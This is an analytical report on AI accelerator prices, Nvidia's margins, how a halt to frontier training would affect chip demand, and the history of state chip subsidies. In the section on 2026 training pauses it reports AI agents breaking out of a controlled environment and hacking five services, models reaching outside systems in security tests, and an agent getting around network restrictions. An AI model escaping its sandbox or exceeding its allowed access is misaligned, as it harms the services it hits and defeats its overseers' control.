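Rental prices respond faster than purchase prices because Nvidia agrees prices with its customers well in advance. An accelerator normally rents for less as it ages and better ones appear, but in 2026 rental prices rose.

Renting an H100 cost slightly under $2 an hour at the start of the year and nearly $3 by August, according to data from the price tracker Silicon Data in World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. The B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. A B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, measured in bit-operations. A company that rented H100s in January and replaced them with B200s in August therefore got about 12% less peak computing per dollar, because the shortage had more than cancelled the gain from the new generation.

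Other trackers also show rents rising, but by different amounts. Ornn Data's figures, reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, show that rents have risen since January by 35% for the H100, 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200. The difference between trackers for the B200 is too large for two extra months to explain easily, and they may be sampling different kinds of contract. In Ornn's figures, every model's rent is 9% to 143% higher than it would be if rents fell steadily over a six-year life.

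List prices also rose. Nebius, a cloud company that rents out accelerators, raised its on-demand rates on 1 October 2026 from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour for an H100 and from $7.15 to $8.50 for a B200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

Epoch's series ends in 2025 and uses purchase prices, so it shows none of this. For a developer that rents its computers, the steady fall in the price of computing that the overhang argument depends on had already stopped in 2026, even though frontier AI training had not been halted.

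### A price fall that can happen only once

The table shows what buyers gain on a chip that costs $25 to make if a halt ends the shortage and the margin falls from 75%.

| Gross margin | Price | Computing per dollar | Equivalent progress at 49% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $100 | 1 | None |
| 50% | $50 | 2 times | 1.7 years |
| 25% | $33 | 3 times | 2.8 years |
| 0% | $25 | 4 times | 3.5 years |

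A margin near 50% is quite plausible, since Nvidia's fell to 53.6% in the slump of 2022, although write-downs of unsold stock probably explain part of that drop. Once the price has fallen to $50, keeping the margin at 50% brings no further gain. Eliminating the margin entirely would bring the total gain to fourfold, but Nvidia couldn't sell at cost for long.

The early discount could hide a slowdown for years. If the price halved at once and chips then improved by only 20% a year, buyers would still be ahead of the trend of 49% a year for a little over three years. After that, they would fall further behind it every year.

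Nvidia's profit would fall faster than its prices. If a chip costs $25 to make, Nvidia earns a gross profit of $75 when it sells the chip for $100 but only $25 when it sells it for $50, so it would have to sell three times as many chips to earn as much. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, a 50% gross margin on the same number of chips would have cut gross profit from about $87 billion to $29 billion. That would still easily cover Nvidia's operating expenses of about $11 billion a quarter, and unit sales would also have to fall by more than about 60% before it made a loss.

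Some of the money Nvidia would lose doesn't go into chip development. Nvidia returned $37.0 billion to shareholders in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, twice what it spent on research in the whole year. A lower margin might therefore reduce share buybacks well before it affected new designs.

TSMC and the memory makers would lose nothing from a lower Nvidia margin alone, because their sales are part of the $25 cost. They would lose revenue if Nvidia ordered fewer parts or memory prices fell. Deloitte expected a fall in AI chip revenue to have little effect on chip factories and toolmakers, because so few of the chips sold are for AI. But each accelerator uses a lot of silicon, and CNAS reports that AI already accounts for most DRAM demand, so such a fall would hurt memory factories at least.

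### Whether suppliers could hold prices by making less

Suppliers might cut output when demand fell, so that buyers never saw the discount. Economic theory gives this objection some support. For a company without close competitors, the formula that Irwin and Klenow used for memory makers gives the most profitable price as

price = cost of one more chip ÷ (1 − 1/e)

where *e* is again the elasticity of demand. With a cost of $25 and a price of $100, *e* is 4/3. If a halt removed half of Nvidia's customers and the rest responded to price as before, *e* would stay the same. Nvidia would then do best to keep charging $100 and sell half as many chips.

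A small fall in demand might not affect the price, because demand could still exceed supply. Nvidia said in November 2026 that demand was "far exceeding supply", according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*.

However, Nvidia's supply commitments would make a large cut in output expensive. About $203 billion of these commitments fall due in fiscal 2028, and Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia expects revenue to grow by about 75% that year, with a gross margin of 72% to 73%. Those forecasts imply production costs of roughly $200 billion to $210 billion, so Nvidia has already promised to buy nearly all the parts it expects to need. Parts that it must pay for anyway don't add to the cost of making one more chip. If they made up half of the $25 in the example, one more chip would cost $12.50 to make, and the most profitable price would be $50.

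This reasoning fails if customers have no use for more chips at any price, which could happen under a full halt. Nvidia would then gain little from a discount and would more likely store parts and renegotiate its contracts.

Memory makers have less control over prices. There are only three large producers, so they can limit output more easily than they used to, and in early 2026 they were keeping to "disciplined output strategies", according to Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026). But Micron's deep production cuts in 2023 didn't stop its prices from roughly halving. A producer that lost HBM orders could switch those lines to ordinary DRAM and make three or four gigabytes of it for each gigabyte of HBM it gave up, which would lower DRAM prices for everyone.

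TrendForce expects DRAM prices to fall even if frontier AI training is not halted. In its main forecast of November 2026, reported in UDN's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下*, prices level off in the second half of 2027 and drop from early 2028, as new capacity opens and server shipments grow more slowly. In its pessimistic case, where server makers and smaller cloud companies cut their purchases, prices start falling in the last quarter of 2027. TrendForce has badly misjudged the size of recent price changes. It first forecast that prices would rise 8% to 13% in the last quarter of 2025, but they rose by nearly half. Still, it is probably right that memory gets cheaper when demand merely grows more slowly than supply.

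Long-term contracts would delay the benefit for some buyers. Several American cloud companies have signed multi-year agreements that limit price increases, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). If those agreements also set minimum prices or quantities, the companies would pay more than the market price for a while.

Suppliers cannot control the accelerators that customers already own. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, buyers acquired about four times as much computing as the industry sold in the last quarter of 2025. Companies that stopped training could use those machines for inference or rent them out, and cloud companies with large debts would need the income. Rents could therefore fall steeply even if Nvidia kept the price of new chips at $100, and cheap rentals would make new chips harder to sell at that price.

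Cutting output would also do little to protect later generations of chips. It might preserve Nvidia's margin, but TSMC, the packaging companies and the memory makers would still lose the orders that pay for new factories. Buyers would miss the early discount and could still face slower progress afterwards.

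## The training pauses of 2026 and the demand for inference

In the second half of 2026, while accelerators were still scarce, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their most advanced training. Customers could still use the companies' existing models, so the pauses resembled a brief, partial version of a training-only halt.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked five services, including the AI model host Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In response, OpenAI mainly paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

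Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had also gained access to outside systems during security tests. It then paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI paused training again after an agent in a training run got around network restrictions on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot. This pause affected only internal research, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). It ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

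| Company and period | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks in the summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same |
| Anthropic, several weeks to late August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Other training; most of the paused work had resumed by 31 August |
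| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | ChatGPT and the service that other companies build on |
| Anthropic, November to at least January | Pretraining of its next flagship model | Smaller research projects |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work was behind schedule in January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic had also suspended public releases of new frontier models, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

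*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on LessWrong, describes the summer's measures as "pacing the frontier", well short of the broad and lasting pause campaigners want. The pauses also created some new work for accelerators. OpenAI ran teams of agents to look for weaknesses in its defences, and it estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the model activity being monitored.

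### Chip sales in the same months

Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended on 25 October was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, according to Playtech's *Nvidia începe să resimtă efectele plecării lui Jensen Huang* (2026). Data centres provided $107.6 billion of that. Data-centre revenue in the previous quarter was $89 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*, so it rose 21% in the three months that included most of the pauses. Nvidia expected total revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter.

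TSMC was just as confident in October, when C.C. Wei said he saw no sign of AI demand cooling and the company raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44%.

These figures are weak evidence that chip demand could survive a long halt, because pauses this small would hardly have affected sales even if buyers had reacted at once. Suppose OpenAI accounted for 15% of Nvidia's data-centre sales, and half of those purchases were for the training it paused. Its two main pauses together lasted 25 days of a 91-day quarter. If it had bought nothing for that training on those days, Nvidia's data-centre revenue would have been about 2% lower, which is too small a difference to detect amid 21% growth.

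Buyers had little reason or opportunity to react. AI developers often rent computers under multi-year contracts. Anthropic has disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's IPO Puts AI Demand In Focus*. A six-week delay in pretraining wouldn't release Anthropic from those commitments. Developers also expected to need the machines again within weeks.

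The shortage would have hidden a larger drop too. According to Tom's Guide's *Did the AI bubble just pop?*, the largest data-centre companies receive only about 60% to 70% of the memory they ask for, and memory makers have already contracted their output for 2026 and 2027. At face value, these figures mean the companies could cut their requests by 30% to 40% before memory makers had any to spare. The real margin is probably smaller, because buyers who expect only part of an order tend to ask for more than they need.

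The pauses also didn't test what happens when customers stop getting better models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. It delayed GPT-6.1 Astra but released GPT-6.2 in November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

### Share prices and forecasts in November

AI shares fell sharply in November, but investors had many other worries. *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*, a Reuters report in Business Standard, attributes the fall mainly to the rising cost of data centres, the debt behind them and doubts about returns. Investors also feared tougher regulation after the US midterm elections. Bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, yielded almost 18%, a sign that lenders saw a serious risk of default. Nvidia also had to deal with Jensen Huang's resignation as chief executive. Its shares rose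 when it rehired him but soon fell again.

SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of worldwide spending on AI accelerators by 28% for 2028, 41% for 2029 and 40% for 2030. Daniel Newman, chief executive of the research firm Futurum, said the reasons included slower growth at leading AI companies, tighter financing and election-related delays to data centres. He doubted that these reasons justified so large a cut. But like SemiAnalysis, he treated the near future as safer, and he described plans for 2027 and most of 2028 as largely settled.

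SemiAnalysis still expects spending to reach $923 billion in 2030, more than double its 2026 estimate, which implies growth of at least 19% a year. Before the cut, it forecast about $1.5 trillion for 2030, which would have required growth of at least 35% a year from the same starting point. The largest reductions are in the years for which chipmakers have committed the least money, and a long halt would also do the most damage in those years.

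By Newman's reading, SemiAnalysis had also cut its price estimate for Feynman Next, a future Nvidia chip, from $191,000 to $118,000. If the chip's performance stayed the same, the lower price would raise performance per dollar by 62%, even though the industry would have less money for later chips.

### How computing divides between training and inference

How much demand a long halt would remove depends on how developers divide their computing among final training runs, experiments and inference, which few of them publish. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and $2 billion on inference. The final training runs of the models it released probably cost less than $1 billion. Most of the research money went to experiments and to models that OpenAI never released.

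Inference's share of computing spending has probably grown since then. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and earned $17 billion in revenue. Those figures don't separate training from inference, but they allow a rough guess. If serving customers took 30 to 50 cents of computing per dollar of revenue, inference cost between $5.1 billion and $8.5 billion, or 52% to 86% of the total. The 30 to 50 cents is an assumption, not a figure from Anthropic.

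The largest training runs use a small share of new chips. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its largest run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If each GPU cost $60,000 including its share of the network, 100,000 would cost $6 billion, less than 6% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in a single quarter. OpenAI can also reuse the GPUs.

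The amount of demand a halt removes could therefore vary widely depending on its wording. A limit on the size of a training run would directly stop only the few largest runs. But developers do many of their experiments to prepare for those runs, so they would have less reason to continue those experiments. Based on OpenAI's 2024 budget, the loss could range from under 15% to about 70% of computing.

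Reinforcement learning makes the division between training and inference less clear. A model has to generate many attempts at a task before it can learn from them, and this takes the same kind of computing as inference. A law against frontier training could therefore reduce demand for inference hardware as well.

### How long inference would take to replace the lost orders

Suppose that inference accounts for a share *s* of accelerator orders and that a halt removes all the rest. If orders for inference grow at a rate *g* each year, total orders return to their old level after

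t = ln(1/s) ÷ ln(1 + g)

years. With half of orders for inference and growth of 50% a year, that takes ln 2 ÷ ln 1.5, or 1.7 years.

| Growth in inference orders | Inference is 30% of orders | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 6.6 years | 3.8 years | 2.0 years |
| 50% a year | 3.0 years | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |
| 100% a year | 1.7 years | 1.0 years | 0.5 years |

The bottom row is close to Nvidia's recent growth, and the top row is close to the growth in SemiAnalysis's revised forecast for all accelerators. A training-only halt might therefore set chip orders back by a few months to several years. Even after recovering, orders would be lower than they would have been without the halt, as long as training and inference demand would otherwise have grown at the same pace.

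The table is also too optimistic because it assumes that companies keep buying new accelerators for inference while their training accelerators sit idle. They would more likely use the idle ones first. Suppose companies own 100 accelerators, half of them for training, and total use has been growing at the same rate as inference. The next table shows how many new accelerators they would need to buy each year.

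| Growth in inference | Bought in the year before the halt | First year | Second year | Third year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 50% a year | 33 | 0 | 13 | 56 | 84 |
| 100% a year | 50 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 400 |

Orders would stop completely at first, rather than fall by half. If inference grew 50% a year, companies would put all the idle machines back to work within 1.7 years and be buying more than before the halt by the third year. If it grew 20% a year, they would buy almost nothing for four years.

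Actual orders would fall less than this. Some of the unmet demand in 2026 was for inference, so customers would quickly take over part of the idle capacity. Data centres would also still buy new accelerators to replace those that break down, and those with limited power could serve more customers by switching to more efficient ones. Still, most of Nvidia's supply commitments fall due before February 2028, so its largest bills could arrive when orders are weakest.

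### Whether people would keep using more AI

*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate that total inference capacity for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools, rose 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. The estimate covers all AI chips sold to date. Much of the increase came from better chips, so the number of chips grew by far less.

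Agents are a good reason to expect demand for inference to keep growing without new frontier models. An agent may call a model dozens of times to finish one task, each time with a long record of what it has done so far. Many companies have barely begun to use agents, and they could spend years finding uses for the models that already exist. Developers who couldn't train a larger model might also use more inference to get better answers from an old one, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem several times.

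Suppliers report strong demand, although they benefit from saying so. Investor.bg's *AI търсенето остава силно* (2026) relays CNBC interviews in which Marc Boroditsky of the cloud company Nebius says demand far exceeds what the company can supply. Cloud companies also report growing interest in AMD's chips for inference, according to Asianet Newsable's *Rival Chipmakers Reportedly Chip Away At Nvidia Customers Since Jensen Huang’s Exit*. But the CNBC interviews describe businesses becoming more careful about AI spending, and Meta and xAI had spare computing capacity.

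The main reason for doubt is that people may buy more AI largely because it keeps getting better. *AI's most explosive hardware trades are hitting a wall* (Gavin and Nguyen, 2026) quotes a market commentator who said in June that delayed model releases could weaken demand for inference, with "significant negative ramifications across tech".

OpenAI's autumn sales give this some support. The Guardian, as relayed by NDTV Profit, reported that the company's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as in September and almost 20% below its internal target. The newspaper attributed the shortfall largely to a disappointing response to GPT-6.2. Sales that stall after one disappointing model might also stall if no new models arrive.

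However, the figures are uncertain. In September Axios had reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. The two outlets may have counted different things, and if both were right about the same measure, revenue had fallen by more than a quarter. OpenAI may also have lost customers to competitors. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at an annual rate, so OpenAI's stall doesn't show that people were using less AI overall.

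If every developer halted training, customers couldn't switch to a better model elsewhere, as they can when one company's model disappoints. Those who had been waiting for the next generation before redesigning their work would also have less reason to wait. This might raise use of existing models for a year or two. After that, growth would depend on finding more tasks that those models could do well enough, and these would gradually run out.

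Financing could cause trouble sooner. Investment firms that promised about $500 billion in data-centre loans in August had paid out nothing by mid-November, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Newcomer's *After Anthropic Euphoria, Nvidia, AMD & the Broader Market*. Lenders were hesitating even while AI companies were free to train better models. They would probably be more cautious if a government banned such training, and companies that rent out accelerators might then be unable to buy new ones even with customers waiting.

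### Fewer chips for each request

More use of AI doesn't always mean more chips, because each new generation can serve more requests:

change in chips needed = growth in computing work ÷ improvement per chip

Under Epoch AI's model, an accelerator in Nvidia's Vera Rubin system can serve about 2.2 times as many agent requests as a GB300. If the amount of work quadruples while companies switch from the GB300 to Vera Rubin, they need 1.8 times as many chips, but if it only doubles, they need 9% fewer. Better software further reduces the number of chips needed.

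Cheaper requests also encourage people to make more of them. If a 1% fall in price raises use by more than 1%, total spending on inference grows as chips improve, and chipmakers can share in that growth; otherwise, better chips reduce their sales. The growth in use over the past few years suggests that it responds strongly to price, but the models were improving at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth was due to price alone.

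### Which chips get better when inference pays for them

Inference customers would pay for different improvements than training customers want. An agent working on a long task needs its whole record kept in memory, and the chip has to read both that record and the model's weights for each new token.

Google already makes separate chips for large-scale training (the TPU 8t) and inference (the TPU 8i), according to Huxiu's *AI推理芯片市场碎片化* (2026). The 8i has 288 gigabytes of HBM, which it can read at 8,601 gigabytes a second. If requests fill that memory and the chip has to read all of it for each token, each request gets at most 30 tokens a second.

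Other designers avoid some of this delay by keeping more data on the processor, in a faster memory called SRAM. Groq, which Nvidia has acquired, built its chips this way, and Nvidia plans to use them alongside Rubin. Cerebras turns an entire wafer into one processor so data travels a shorter distance. Both approaches produce answers quickly, but SRAM holds little data for its cost, so the largest models still need HBM or a great many chips.

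Customers can also divide one request between different machines. Intel and SambaNova propose using GPUs to read the prompt, which involves a lot of parallel arithmetic, and SambaNova's chips to generate the answer. Ordinary processors would run an agent's tools. If more companies worked this way, some of the money now spent on general-purpose accelerators would go to several kinds of specialised chip.

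Peak speed per dollar would be a poor guide to this kind of progress. Epoch AI's inference index instead estimates how many agents a chip can serve at once, each with about 262,000 tokens already in memory and 1,000 new ones to process. On that measure, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of Nvidia's older H200, a much larger gain than in 8-bit arithmetic speed. Even at twice the price, it would serve four times as many agents per dollar. The index is theoretical, though, and in a test with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved only about half the predicted speed.

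A training-only halt would probably leave strong incentives to improve memory, the links between chips in a rack, and low-precision arithmetic. Companies would have less reason to improve the networks that let tens of thousands of accelerators train one model together, or to develop successors to training chips like the TPU 8t. HBM suppliers would be safer than under a full halt, unless customers moved heavily to chips that use SRAM instead.

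This specialisation would also limit how much of the new hardware developers could use for training when the halt ended. Inference chips would be useful for generating a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, but less so for pretraining, which needs fast arithmetic and constant communication across a very large cluster. Developers might have to order new machines before they could start their largest runs, even if inference had become much cheaper over several years.

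## State funding for chips, from SEMATECH to the CHIPS Act and China's funds

If inference customers did not replace the orders lost in a halt, governments could pay for chip development. They have supported the industry from the start, and some of their reasons have little to do with AI. Bown and Wang (2024) trace recent concern about chips to the rise of China's industry and the risk of concentrating production in a few other parts of East Asia. Both concerns would remain if developers stopped training new models.

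In the 1960s the American government helped chipmakers by buying most of their integrated circuits. Later programmes have mostly paid companies to do research or build factories and left them to find their own customers. In a halt, this kind of funding would help less than government purchases, because chipmakers would be short of customers.

### Japan's VLSI project

In 1975 a senior member of NTT, Japan's telephone company, visited IBM and saw what he took to be a one-megabit chip for IBM's next series of computers. The following year Japan's trade ministry started a four-year project on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), which puts many more components on a chip, to help Japanese computer makers match IBM. According to METI, the ministry's successor, the research cost about 73 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion. The recipients were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric,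 NEC, Toshiba and two of their joint ventures.

About 100 researchers from the five companies and a state laboratory worked together in rented space at NEC, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*. They studied basic problems that all the companies shared, such as printing finer circuits and growing better silicon crystals. They left out design work close to products, where the companies competed.

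The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Impressive Achievements in Microfabrication Equipment* describes two important kinds of machine that the joint research helped to produce. One was a fast electron-beam writer, which proved useful for making masks. The other was the stepper, which projects a reduced image of one chip onto the wafer, moves the wafer and repeats. Earlier machines projected a full-size pattern onto the whole wafer at once. Nikon, which built the prototype stepper, became a leading supplier.

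Sigurdson (2004) explains in *VLSI Revisited* that the project's planners thought chipmakers would need electron beams to print circuits in the 1980s, but engineers kept improving optical machines instead. An American company, GCA, held about 90% of the stepper market until the early 1980s, when Nikon and then Canon began to overtake it. The project helped to create a valuable industry even though its planners were wrong about its main technology.

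METI reports that Japan's share of the world chip market rose from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988, and that products using the project's results earned more than 2.2 trillion yen in five years. But METI is describing its predecessor's best-known success, and the sales don't show what the companies would have achieved without the project. Sigurdson cites insiders who think only the equipment makers benefited. He also credits the companies' quality control and their willingness to invest profits from other businesses in chips. Private money paid for most of the expansion that followed the state-assisted research.

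Some researchers wanted a second stage, but it never happened. Optical printing had made it less urgent, and American trade officials were accusing Japan of unfairly supporting its companies. Diplomatic pressure could also affect chip funding during an international AI halt, especially if other governments suspected that the research was meant to prepare for resuming training.

### SEMATECH and the research that members stopped doing

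Japan's success alarmed American chipmakers, and in 1987 fourteen of them formed a research consortium called SEMATECH to improve American manufacturing technology. According to Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year, and the Defense Department contributed up to $100 million. The money first went mainly to a shared laboratory in Texas, but by 1991 more than half of the budget went to projects with toolmakers.

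Irwin and Klenow considered two reasons for companies to join SEMATECH. Members might jointly fund research that none would fund alone because competitors would also benefit, in which case SEMATECH should raise their total research spending. Or they might share work that each would otherwise have done separately, which should lower that spending.

Irwin and Klenow compared SEMATECH members with other American chip companies between 1970 and 1993. They controlled for each company's age and earlier research spending, lasting differences between companies, and industry-wide changes. Membership lowered research spending as a share of sales by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. A reduction of 1.4 points implied that members spent about $300 million a year less than they would have without SEMATECH.

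SEMATECH members' average research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, while other companies' rose from 7.4% to 11.3%. The estimated cut is the difference between what members spent and what Irwin and Klenow thought they would otherwise have spent.

The $300 million includes the members' payments to SEMATECH, so the reduction in their own laboratories was larger. With half of a $200 million budget coming from members, the yearly changes were roughly:

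| Spending | Change, $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Members' research in their own laboratories | −400 |
| Members' payments to SEMATECH | +100 |
| Government payments to SEMATECH | +100 |
| Total | −200 |

On this estimate, public money didn't add to total research spending at all. That need not have slowed progress, because several companies could use the same result. Irwin and Klenow represent this as

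useful research = a member's own research + θ × SEMATECH's research

where θ is the value to one member of a dollar that SEMATECH spends. If fourteen equal members together cut $400 million, each cut about $29 million. To lose nothing, each would need to get $29 million of value from SEMATECH's $200 million, so θ would be only about 0.14.

This result suggests that, during a halt, a government that offered chipmakers $1 billion for research couldn't assume they would do $1 billion more of it. But companies with shrinking budgets could preserve some of their progress by sharing work. They would probably save less than SEMATECH's fourteen members did, because only TSMC, Samsung and Intel now compete to make the most advanced logic chips, so there is less duplicated work to eliminate.

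The dollar figure also rests on limited evidence. The sample included only six of the fourteen members, and the method couldn't detect whether SEMATECH changed research at other companies. Irwin and Klenow found no clear effect on productivity. They also warned against crediting SEMATECH with the American industry's recovery, because the dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and demand had shifted from memory towards processors.

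Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, argue that sharing research can even increase the total amount companies spend on it. Suppose two companies must each spend $90 million on the same preliminary work and $30 million on their own product, which will earn $100 million. Alone, each would lose $20 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $75 million and makes a $25 million profit, so their combined research spending rises from nothing to $150 million.

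Flamm and Wang also note that members paid more into SEMATECH after its public funding ended in 1996 than they had before, so government money may have mattered more for starting the cooperation than for maintaining it. But the members were selling into a growing market. In a long halt, their dues would fall along with their sales unless they agreed to pay a larger share of those sales.

### The CHIPS Act: factories first

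Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022, after the pandemic chip shortage and growing worry about dependence on Taiwan. NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* describes the act's grants and loans for factories and research, plus its tax credits. Of the $52.7 billion in direct funding, $39 billion was for manufacturing and about $11 billion for research run by the Commerce Department. Most of the rest was for defence.

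The largest CHIPS Act grants went to Intel ($7.9 billion), TSMC ($6.6 billion), Micron (about $6.2 billion) and Samsung ($4.7 billion). The clearest result so far is a change in where companies make chips. TSMC's first Arizona factory began 4-nanometre production in late 2024, using a process TSMC had already run in Taiwan for about two years. This makes American supply more secure, but it doesn't give buyers a better chip or a lower price.

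The research funding has been less stable. The Biden administration promised up to $7.4 billion to Natcast, a non-profit it chose to run a National Semiconductor Technology Center, where companies and universities could test new processes and designs. In August 2025 the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the arrangement illegal and said the Commerce Department would take the money back. Natcast then laid off most of its staff. In December the department agreed to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up developing light sources for EUV lithography, in return for shares.

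In August 2025, the US government exchanged $8.9 billion of promised support for about 10% of Intel. Of that support, $5.7 billion came from unpaid CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion from a programme to make chips for the military. Intel got the grant money sooner and no longer had to meet most of the construction targets that came with it. The government now has a financial interest in Intel's survival, but owning shares is a looser commitment to new technology than paying for a particular factory or process.

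Intel delayed and cancelled factories despite the offer of billions in public money, which shows how much subsidised companies still depend on customers. In July 2025 it warned investors that it might stop developing its 14A process and later ones if it couldn't find a large outside customer. It also cancelled a German factory for which it had expected almost €10 billion in subsidies. Earlier that year it had delayed its first Ohio factory, originally due in 2025, until 2030 or 2031. Weak demand was only part of the reason, because Intel was also short of cash.

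The tax credit depends on private decisions in the same way, because a company receives it only if it builds. In 2025 Congress raised the credit from 25% to 35% of the cost of factories and tools that enter service from 2026, provided that construction starts by the end of 2026.

A 35% credit would lower the owner's cost for the $20 billion factory in the earlier example to $13 billion. If demand were certain to return in three years, the factory's earnings would be worth $19.6 billion today, so the credit would make a slightly unprofitable project a good one. If demand might return in one year but had a 50% chance of never returning, the earnings would be worth only $11.9 billion, and the owner would still do better to wait. Credits of this size could keep construction going through a halt with a credible end date, but might not in an open-ended one.

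### China's funds and its protected market

China has gone further in replacing ordinary commercial motives. In 2014 it created a national investment fund for chips to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. METI puts the fund at 138.7 billion yuan, or $20.6 billion. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026, first issued in 2024) uses an outside estimate of $47 billion. The larger figure may include the fund's second phase, which added about 204 billion yuan in 2019. A third phase added 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, in 2024.

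The funds buy shares in chipmakers such as SMIC, China's largest foundry, and in suppliers of tools and materials. Local governments have their own funds, which METI put at about 333 billion yuan in 2017. Chinese chip companies received direct subsidies worth 1.3% to 4.1% of their sales between 2009 and 2017, compared with at most 0.5% for the Japanese companies around the time of the VLSI project.

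Goldberg and colleagues conclude that China's support is not exceptional for the size of its market. They treat their Chinese totals as rough, because provinces do much of the spending and it is unclear what the outside estimates include. China's results were modest for decades, although its policies were similar to its neighbours'. Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.

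American export controls have limited China's access to that technology. SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it relies on the slower and more expensive multi-pass printing that EUV replaced elsewhere. It still produced a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone in 2023, about five years after TSMC introduced its own 7-nanometre process. By late 2025 SMIC was making a denser chip for Huawei that came closer to TSMC's 5-nanometre process of 2020.

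Huawei's AI chips lag further behind. Its September 2025 roadmap lists the Ascend 950, planned for 2026, at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, half the speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The Ascend 970, planned for late 2028, would be four times as fast as the 950 but still slower than Nvidia's B200 from 2024. Huawei partly makes up for this by linking thousands of chips together. Some of its earlier AI chips also contained silicon that TSMC had made for an intermediary, but TSMC stopped supplying that intermediary in 2024.

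China's experience shows that a government can keep chips improving when normal trade breaks down, but its chipmakers still had customers. The export controls removed much of Huawei's foreign competition, and in 2025 Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying some of Nvidia's chips. Those companies still wanted accelerators, so they had more reason to buy Huawei's. A halt that China joined would shrink this protected market too. If China stayed out, its companies would probably keep improving accelerators for domestic customers, although they would have fewer new foreign designs to learn from.

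### What subsidies usually pay for

Goldberg and colleagues identified 58 government policies to support chips in 17 countries between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 34 aimed to improve or expand production and 30 supported research, and some did both. But these counts give small and large programmes the same weight, and the CHIPS Act gave factories more than three times as much money as research.

They also used wafer prices from 2004 to 2019 to estimate how much subsidies lowered foundries' costs. After adjusting for wages, quality, technology and experience, they found that production cost 4% to 7% less in six other countries and regions than in Taiwan. They attribute the difference to subsidies, although it would also include any other advantage they couldn't measure.

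A reduction of that size would not make up for losing AI customers. In the earlier example of a new TSMC node, the cost of a wafer rose from $15,300 to $19,800 when AI orders vanished before construction. A 7% reduction would lower it to about $18,400, still 20% above the original cost. A 35% credit on factories and tools would lower it to about $16,900. But TSMC develops and first produces its newest processes in Taiwan, where it couldn't claim the American credit.

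Subsidised factories also need orders to become more efficient. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that a foundry's costs fall by 22% each time its experience doubles, where

experience = own output of this node + 0.18 × own output of other nodes + 0.14 × other countries' output of this node

A foundry therefore learns about a seventh as much from a new wafer made elsewhere as from one of its own. Suppose a foundry has made 1 million wafers on a node and 2 million on others, while foreign foundries have made 5 million on the same node. Its experience is equivalent to having made 2.06 million wafers on that node itself. If it lost access to the foreign experience, that figure would fall to 1.36 million and its costs would be about 16% higher.

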